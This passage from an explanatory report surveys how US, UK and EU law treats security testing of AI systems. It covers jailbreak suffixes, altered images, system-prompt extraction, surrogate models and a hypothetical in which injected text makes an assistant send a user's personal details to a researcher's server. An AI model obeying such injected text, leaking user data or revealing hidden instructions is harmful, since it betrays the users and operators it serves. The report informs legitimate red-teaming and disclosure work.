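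The Register largely agreed with that argument. She narrowed the proposal to generative AI offered as an online service, the only setting for which the supporters had shown problems. She thought the research was valuable and likely to be lawful under copyright. But an exemption requires proof that section 1201 is causing the difficulty, and according to the 2024 rule in the Federal Register (2024), the evidence must make this more likely than not. The Register went through the three barriers that the supporters had described:

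| Barrier | How researchers get past it | The Register's view |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Opening a new account after a ban | Logging in with valid details isn't circumvention, although hacking the login system could be |
| Rate limits | Waiting between requests or changing internet address | Waiting is closer to obeying the limit, and a rate limit doesn't require a key or process to gain access |
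| Safeguards | Jailbreak prompts or further training | Safeguards let through an almost unlimited variety of prompts, so they don't control access |

The Register considered Zou and colleagues' suffixes the example most like traditional circumvention, but thought they might not bypass the model's training any more than a cleverly worded prompt does. An altered photograph should be even less like circumvention, because it goes through the same upload page and image encoder as any other photograph and unlocks nothing. The Register didn't consider altered photographs, so this is an inference from her reasoning.

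The Register also found no specific project that researchers had abandoned because of section 1201. One team had cut back its tests of Baidu's Ernie chatbot because Baidu was suspending accounts, not because of the statute. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts and finished his project. Such proof is hard to find, because researchers who drop an idea on a lawyer's advice seldom say so publicly. But the exemption's supporters could have collected statements about particular projects. Without them, the Register had only general claims that researchers were afraid. She added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar research without an exemption was illegal.

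The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register, supported an exemption. It agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. Many assistants have a *system prompt*, hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. The agency argued that a jailbreak circumvents an access control if it makes the model reveal these instructions. This argument is more persuasive than the supporters' general case, because the hidden text may itself be a copyrighted work and the model's training is meant to keep users from seeing it.

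In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used prompts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions. It relied on section 1201, the CFAA and trade-secret law. Although these were allegations against a competitor, they show that a company may invoke section 1201 over a prompt. A tester can avoid most of this risk by not trying to extract system prompts and measuring only whether an input changes the answer.

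The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced that the Librarian had adopted the Register's recommendations in full. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasons for refusing the petition good news, because they suggest that common testing methods don't violate section 1201. That reading is fair, but the Register said only that a violation was "unlikely", based on a thin record, and a court could disagree. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, had also warned that even a successful petition would leave researchers exposed to liability under the CFAA. They proposed that Congress create a safe harbor for research on generative AI services.

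The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security exemption should continue until October 2030. Petitions for new exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, so a proposal on AI research that missed that date would have to wait for the following round. The Office has grouped the new proposals into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and supporters can reply until 22 March.

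### Training a surrogate on a target's answers

Contract law poses the most direct legal risk to someone who collects a target's outputs. The terms that Siva Kumar and colleagues used prohibited reverse engineering, building databases from the service's content and making derivative works. A tester who stores 6,400 labelled pictures and trains a surrogate on them might violate all three prohibitions. OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to develop competing models. A surrogate that a university team uses only to build attacks probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but the team couldn't use that argument against a broader ban on training.

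Conduct that doesn't violate the CFAA can still breach a contract. This distinction mattered in the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that hiQ had raised serious doubts about whether collecting public data could violate the CFAA. Later that year the trial judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

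American courts normally award money for a breach of contract to cover the injured party's actual loss, not to punish. A hundred wrong descriptions of butterflies cost an AI company almost nothing, so a large award seems unlikely. The company could still ask a court to stop the research, or close the account without going to court.

Copyright law may sometimes override the contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims over the mass copying of posts from its social network, partly because they conflicted with copyright law. Other courts have enforced contracts against copying more readily. The question matters for surrogates because an AI company may have no copyright in its model's answers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work must have a human author. A label such as "cat" is also too short to be copyrighted.

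Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's parameters can easily qualify. But the federal statute expressly excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of learning a secret, and a surrogate doesn't reveal the target's parameters. A trade-secret claim against a project like that of Papernot and colleagues therefore looks weak, unless the tester had agreed to keep something confidential.

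A trade secret claim becomes stronger as more data is copied. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court said that taking so many could still amount to improper means. An AI company could make the same argument against someone who collected millions of answers to build a substitute for its product. A few thousand queries for a security test are much easier to defend.

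A company can weaken its own trade secret claim by exposing the information it wants to protect. Outsiders could collect the scores of Proofpoint's filter from bounce messages, so Proofpoint would have had trouble showing that it took reasonable steps to keep the scores secret. It could still have claimed the model's parameters as a secret.

### Publishing the results

The CFAA covers what people do to computers and does not restrict what they write about it afterwards. The First Amendment generally protects truthful publications about a product's flaws, but a tester who signed a confidentiality agreement to join a private bounty has given up some of that freedom. Publishing can also expose a trade secret, so printing a company's hidden instructions is riskier than reporting a success rate.

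Publishing attack code is legally riskier than describing an attack in prose, because Section 1201 separately bans distributing tools designed mainly to get around access controls, and the Librarian's exemptions don't apply to that ban. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting or linking to a program that decrypted DVDs, even though the court accepted that computer code is a form of speech. If the Register is right that jailbreaks don't circumvent anything, the ban doesn't cover the search code that Zou and colleagues released. A program that extracts system prompts would be riskier to release if courts accept the telecommunications agency's view.

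### State AI laws

Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). The bills came from seven states, and four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. They require large AI developers to take steps such as assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. They create no offences or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for good-faith, authorised security research that uses an advanced AI model.

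Disclose.io infers that laws requiring developers to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks will have the indirect effect of giving them another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test. A Michigan bill lists a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the risks that developers must plan for, without distinguishing criminals from authorised testers. The bill concerns events with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary security test causes. But a developer can't tell from a single request how much harm will follow, so it may refuse all requests of that kind. AI companies were refusing such requests before legislators wrote these bills, so it is hard to say how many more refusals the laws will cause.

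Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack more carefully, as accessing a computer, system or network "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and thereby impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. A test the owner has authorised is therefore not a cyberattack. An altered photograph submitted without permission would probably also fall outside the definition if it only produces a wrong answer, because it does not impair any data or system.

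Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's definition to other states but notes that it isn't a safe harbor. The definition affects which risks a developer must plan for, but it doesn't stop the developer from treating an authorized test as misuse. If an AI assistant refuses to help with such a test, the tester can't use the definition to make the developer lift the refusal.

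## The law in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's main law against hacking is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. It contains no defence for security research. The government plans to introduce one, but as reported, it would protect very few people who test AI systems. In the European Union, each country has its own hacking offences, which must meet minimum standards in a 2013 directive. Belgium and Portugal protect researchers who meet certain conditions. Germany has promised to protect researchers but has not yet done so.

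### Consent under the Computer Misuse Act

Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Running a program counts as access, so a person can commit the offence without bypassing any security measure. Uploading a photograph to a chat assistant makes the company's computer run a program, and whether that is lawful depends on authorisation.

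Under section 17(5) of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. A customer has consent to use the assistant, but it is less clear whether that consent covers inputs designed to mislead it.

In 1999 the House of Lords held that an American Express employee, who was allowed to open only the customer accounts assigned to her, had gained unauthorised access by opening others. It reasoned that permission to see some data doesn't extend to similar data. A tester who sees only the answers to their own inputs is in a better legal position than she was.

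The other decision, *DPP v Lennon* (2006), is less reassuring. A teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer. He argued that a mail server exists to receive email, so its owner had consented to every message. The High Court held that the owner consents to ordinary email but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. It suggested asking what the company would have said if he had requested permission first.

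An AI company would probably refuse a tester permission to send text designed to defeat its safety training, and its terms may already prohibit it, though it might not object to a doctored picture of a butterfly. A jailbreak therefore looks riskier in Britain than in the United States, where *Van Buren* made the purpose of the access much less important. This is an inference from cases about other technology, and a British court could still decide that breaking a usage rule doesn't cancel the company's consent to a customer's access.

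The other offences in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* also depend on authorisation. They cover impairment (section 3), serious damage (section 3ZA) and tools (section 3A).

| Section | Offence | Maximum sentence | An altered input sent from the tester's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorised access | 2 years | Probably no offence if it only causes a wrong answer, less certain for a jailbreak |
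| 3 | Unauthorised act intended to impair a computer, or reckless about doing so | 10 years | Unlikely, unless it disrupts the service or damages data |
| 3ZA | Unauthorised act that causes or risks serious damage | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases | No, in any ordinary test |
| 3A | Making, supplying or obtaining tools for these offences | 2 years | Not by sending it, but publishing the attack code might count |

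Section 3 covers impairing "the operation of any program", even temporarily. A prosecutor could argue that a picture that makes a classifier label a dog as an aeroplane does this. The defence that a wrong answer leaves the program intact is weaker here than under the American damage provision, because the British offence doesn't require damage. Recklessness is enough, even without intent, so a tester who knows that an input might crash the service can't rely on having hoped that it wouldn't.

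Publishing attack code is an offence under section 3A if the publisher intends it to help someone commit one of the other offences, or believes that it is likely to. Whether this covers the search code that Zou and colleagues released depends partly on whether a jailbreak is itself an offence. Prosecutors are supposed to consider whether a tool has a substantial legitimate use, which helps researchers whose published code other laboratories use to test their models.

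Good motives are not a defence. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, and fined him £400. He had donated to a tsunami appeal online, begun to suspect that the website was fake, and used a simple technique to check it. The Crown Prosecution Service, in its guidance *Computer Misuse Act*, tells prosecutors to consider the public interest. This may spare a careful researcher a trial, but the researcher can't know the prosecutor's decision in advance.

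### The campaign for a statutory defence

Campaigners want Parliament to add a *statutory defence*, which a researcher could use in court to avoid conviction. In January 2024 the Labour Party, then in opposition, proposed a change to the definition of unauthorised access. *New Clause 52* (TheyWorkForYou, 2024) would have protected people who reasonably believed that the system's owner would have consented if the owner had known about the access and the reasons for it. This would have helped most testers who look for flaws to report them, though perhaps not those who test the systems of a company that openly forbids testing. The bill it was meant to amend lapsed when the government called an election that year.

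Labour won the election, but progress has been slow. Supporters of the defence withdrew an amendment in January 2025 and others in early 2026, according to *Latest News* from the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the defence. On 3 December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at a defence that would protect researchers "as long as they meet certain safeguards". The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, included reform of the Act in a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

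A bill with a very similar name, UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), became an Act on 8 July 2026, but its long title concerns organisations that act for foreign powers and doesn't mention computer misuse. That month, the campaign wrote in *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* that it still expected the reform in a "forthcoming" National Security Bill. In August, the official text of section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* showed no outstanding changes.

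Campaigners had also hoped to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to reform the Computer Misuse Act, but the bill contained no such reform when the government introduced it. The bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

The promised defence may also do little for AI research. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May, from unnamed people briefed on the plans, that the defence would have these limits:

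- It would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.
- They would have to do the work themselves and could not direct others to do it.
- Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify.

About 300 people held that accreditation, 0.4% of the industry's nearly 70,000 workers. Even they would gain little from the proposal when testing an AI model. Sending an altered picture isn't scanning. A tester who must stop at the first success also can't measure a success rate. It is unclear whether a researcher who lets a program generate and send the inputs has done the work personally. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the final version may be broader.

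The campaign prefers to judge the activity rather than the person's qualifications alone. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), the campaign's framework covers whether the benefits outweigh the harms, whether the researcher took reasonable steps to minimise risk, what they intended, and whether they were competent. A test on the researcher's own account with invented data would do well on all of these. The government is concerned that criminals might use a broad defence as cover, but prosecutors could challenge a false claim with evidence of what the person did, such as whether they kept stolen data or reported the flaw.

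### What the European directive requires

The EU's Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, requires member states other than Denmark to treat certain acts as crimes. Each state writes its own detailed offences and handles prosecutions. Illegal access must be a crime at least where someone intentionally enters a system without right by infringing a security measure, and the case isn't minor. The directive also covers serious interference with a system, damage to data, interception, and tools designed mainly for these crimes.

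Under this minimum standard, sending a picture through the ordinary upload page is unlikely to be illegal access, because the tester logs in properly and infringes no security measure. A jailbreak is harder to classify because a company could call its model's safety training a security measure, although the training controls what the model will answer, not who can enter the system. The US Register of Copyrights reasoned similarly when she doubted that safeguards control access.

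The directive's introduction adds that breaking terms of service should not lead to criminal liability when it is the only reason for calling the access unauthorised, and that a person whom a company assigns to test its security lacks criminal intent. Neither statement binds national courts as the directive's articles do, and member states may adopt stricter offences. The directive therefore makes prosecution for a harmless test less likely, but researchers still have to check the law of each country involved.

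### Protection in Belgium, Portugal and Germany

Belgium introduced a legal route for uninvited testing in February 2023 and revised it in 2024, when it put newer EU cybersecurity rules into national law. A researcher doesn't need the owner's permission but must meet these conditions:

- They have no intention to defraud or cause harm.
- They send a short report to the organisation and to Belgium's cybersecurity centre, the CCB, within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours.
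- They do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw.
- They don't publish it without the CCB's consent.

Tests of certain sensitive bodies, such as the police and intelligence services, also need written agreement beforehand.

The main advantage of the Belgian conditions over a prosecutor's discretion is that they are fairly clear. But the ban on publishing without consent has no fixed end date, unlike the 45-day and 60-day limits that CERT/CC and Transluce use. A slow vendor can't block publication on its own, but if the CCB agrees with the vendor, the researcher must wait or risk losing protection.

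Portugal added its protection for security researchers to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, which was passed in December 2025 and took effect in April 2026. As Computer Weekly describes it, researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They must not cause harm, for example by flooding a service with traffic or installing malware, and they must delete any data they obtained within ten days after the vulnerability is fixed. The decree also requires them to report to the national cybersecurity centre, and it doesn't protect people who act for financial gain beyond their normal professional pay. A salaried university researcher can easily meet that last condition, but it may exclude a freelancer who tests a company's systems in the hope of a reward.

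Both laws protect people who look for *vulnerabilities*, which EU law defines as weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. A text that makes an assistant leak a user's details clearly reveals one. A picture of a butterfly that makes an assistant describe a bedroom with cats may not, so the protection might not apply, though such a picture is also less likely to break the law. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because they may be serious enough for a company to object to but don't fit neatly into laws about computer security.

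Germany almost certainly does not yet protect researchers, although the CyberUp Campaign lists it among the countries that do. *Raus aus der Grauzone*, an August 2026 article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, gives a more detailed account. It reports that the previous government never got beyond a ministry draft and that the current one has only promised reform.

A German draft law from November 2024 would have made access lawful if the researcher intended to find and report a security flaw and the access was necessary to find it. The government collapsed days after the ministry published the draft. Without that change, it is still an offence to get past special protection to reach data meant for someone else. Submitting an altered photograph to an AI system doesn't seem to do that. A researcher who finds exposed customer records is at greater risk. Lilith Wittmann faced a criminal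 complaint after she reported a serious flaw in an app belonging to the CDU, a political party, even though she had given the party time to fix it before the public found out.

*Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German Informatics Society, also covers trade secret and copyright law, so changing the criminal code alone might not be enough. According to netzpolitik.org's article, the society wants the law to make the researcher's intent a central criterion and to punish the criminal use of hacking tools, not their creation. That would be a clearer rule for attack code than Britain's section 3A. The society calls Poland's approach the most liberal in Europe, because Polish law expressly exempts people who act only to secure systems.

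### Who must receive and pass on reports

Two EU laws cover what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. NIS2, a directive from 2022, requires every member state to appoint one of its computer security incident response teams, the public bodies that help organisations deal with attacks, as coordinator. The coordinator acts as an intermediary between researchers and vendors, helps people who report flaws, negotiates disclosure timetables and manages flaws that affect several organisations. Researchers may ask to remain anonymous. If a flaw could have a significant effect in more than one member state, the coordinator works with its counterparts there.

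NIS2 suits the disclosure of transferable attacks well, because a researcher in Lisbon can report to one coordinator instead of finding every affected company in Europe. But the coordinator still has to know which products are affected, and NIS2 doesn't give it a way to test them all. The directive encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers but doesn't create a safe harbor, which is one reason protection differs so much between countries.

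The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices. From 11 September 2026 they must report any *actively exploited* vulnerability in their products to the coordinator and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning this, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. They must also report severe security incidents, on a slightly different timetable.

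A good-faith tester's discovery doesn't trigger this reporting deadline, because "actively exploited" means that a malicious actor has used the flaw. This is sensible, since companies might otherwise treat every helpful report as a regulatory problem. But a vendor can then receive a working attack from a researcher without having to tell the authorities. Researchers who want the coordinator to know may need to send the report themselves.

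From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a policy on coordinated disclosure, provide a contact address and fix vulnerabilities without delay. A company that finds a flaw in a component made by someone else must tell its maintainer. This could help when a shop's assistant runs on another developer's model, because the shop would have to pass the report on if its assistant counts as a product under the Act. A phone app usually counts, along with the remote processing that its maker designed and that it needs to work, but a chat assistant offered only through a website may not. Most cars fall outside the Act because they have their own safety rules.

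### Outside evaluators under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, must carry out and document adversarial testing, though they can do it themselves. The European Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help, but the Act gives other outsiders no right to test.

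The Act doesn't protect researchers from retaliation either. It extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report violations of it, but only to those who learned of the violation through their work, such as employees and contractors. A researcher with an ordinary customer account will rarely qualify.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. In its chapter on safety and security, they agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models with systemic risk, with some exceptions. They also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for the evaluators' tests and publications, which corresponds to the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues had proposed in 2024. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

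- They don't deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They don't deliberately access or misuse confidential user data, and they limit and delete any they come across.
- They don't use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety.
- They don't use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the developer's published disclosure procedure.

That procedure may not normally delay publication beyond 30 business days (about six weeks) after the developer learns of the findings. The developer can take longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. This is much better for researchers than a confidentiality agreement that lasts until the company consents.

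Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. The promise not to retaliate appears to protect only evaluators whom the developer has accepted, because it follows from the duty to give evaluators access, and developers publish criteria for choosing them. A tester who wants this protection should apply before starting. The code also can't bind prosecutors, so even an accepted evaluator is still subject to national criminal law if their work goes beyond what the developer authorised.

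### One test from London, Brussels and Lisbon

Suppose a company runs the same chat assistant in Britain, Belgium and Portugal, on servers in each country. It has no bug bounty or safe harbor, and its terms forbid bypassing protective measures. Without asking the company's permission, a salaried researcher in each country opens an account, enters invented personal details and pastes in an attack text developed on an open model. At 10 a.m. on Monday, the assistant sends the details to the researcher's server, much as Le Chat did in 2024.

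| | London | Brussels | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Get written permission | No permission needed for an ordinary company | No permission needed |
| First report | No deadline, and reporting gives no legal protection | Company and CCB by 10 a.m. on Tuesday | Company and national centre immediately |
| Full report | No set date | By 10 a.m. on Thursday | No separate deadline |
| Further tests | Only with permission | Only what is necessary to verify the flaw | Only what is necessary to find the flaw |
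| Data obtained | Data protection law applies to real personal details | Keep no more than necessary | Delete within ten days of the fix |
| Publication | No special rule | Only with the CCB's consent | Keep the data confidential, and agree a date with the company |

The researcher in London should have obtained permission before the test, because nothing else would have given secure protection. They should now stop, report the leak and keep a record of what they did and why. This may persuade a prosecutor that a trial isn't in the public interest, but it can't make unauthorised access lawful. The defence that The Record described wouldn't help either, because pasting text into an assistant isn't scanning.

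The researchers in Brussels and Lisbon can still gain legal protection by acting quickly. If the company fixes the flaw on a Friday, the researcher in Lisbon has until the Monday ten days later to delete the data. Neither should run the attack another 24 times to estimate how often it works, as Fu and colleagues did with 25 conversations. One or two successes prove that the leak exists, and a strict reading of "necessary" might allow no more. Once the company has the report, the researchers can ask it to agree to a larger test.

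The Belgian and Portuguese protections are weaker when an assistant runs on servers in another country, as real assistants often do. Belgium's procedure covers systems located in Belgium, and neither country can waive American law for a test of a server in California. The US Justice Department's charging policy would bind only federal prosecutors there. Britain's Computer Misuse Act can apply to someone in London who tests a computer abroad. In all three countries, the company may still close the researcher's account. Trying the same text on a competitor's assistant is a new test, which requires new permission in Britain and new reports in Belgium and Portugal.
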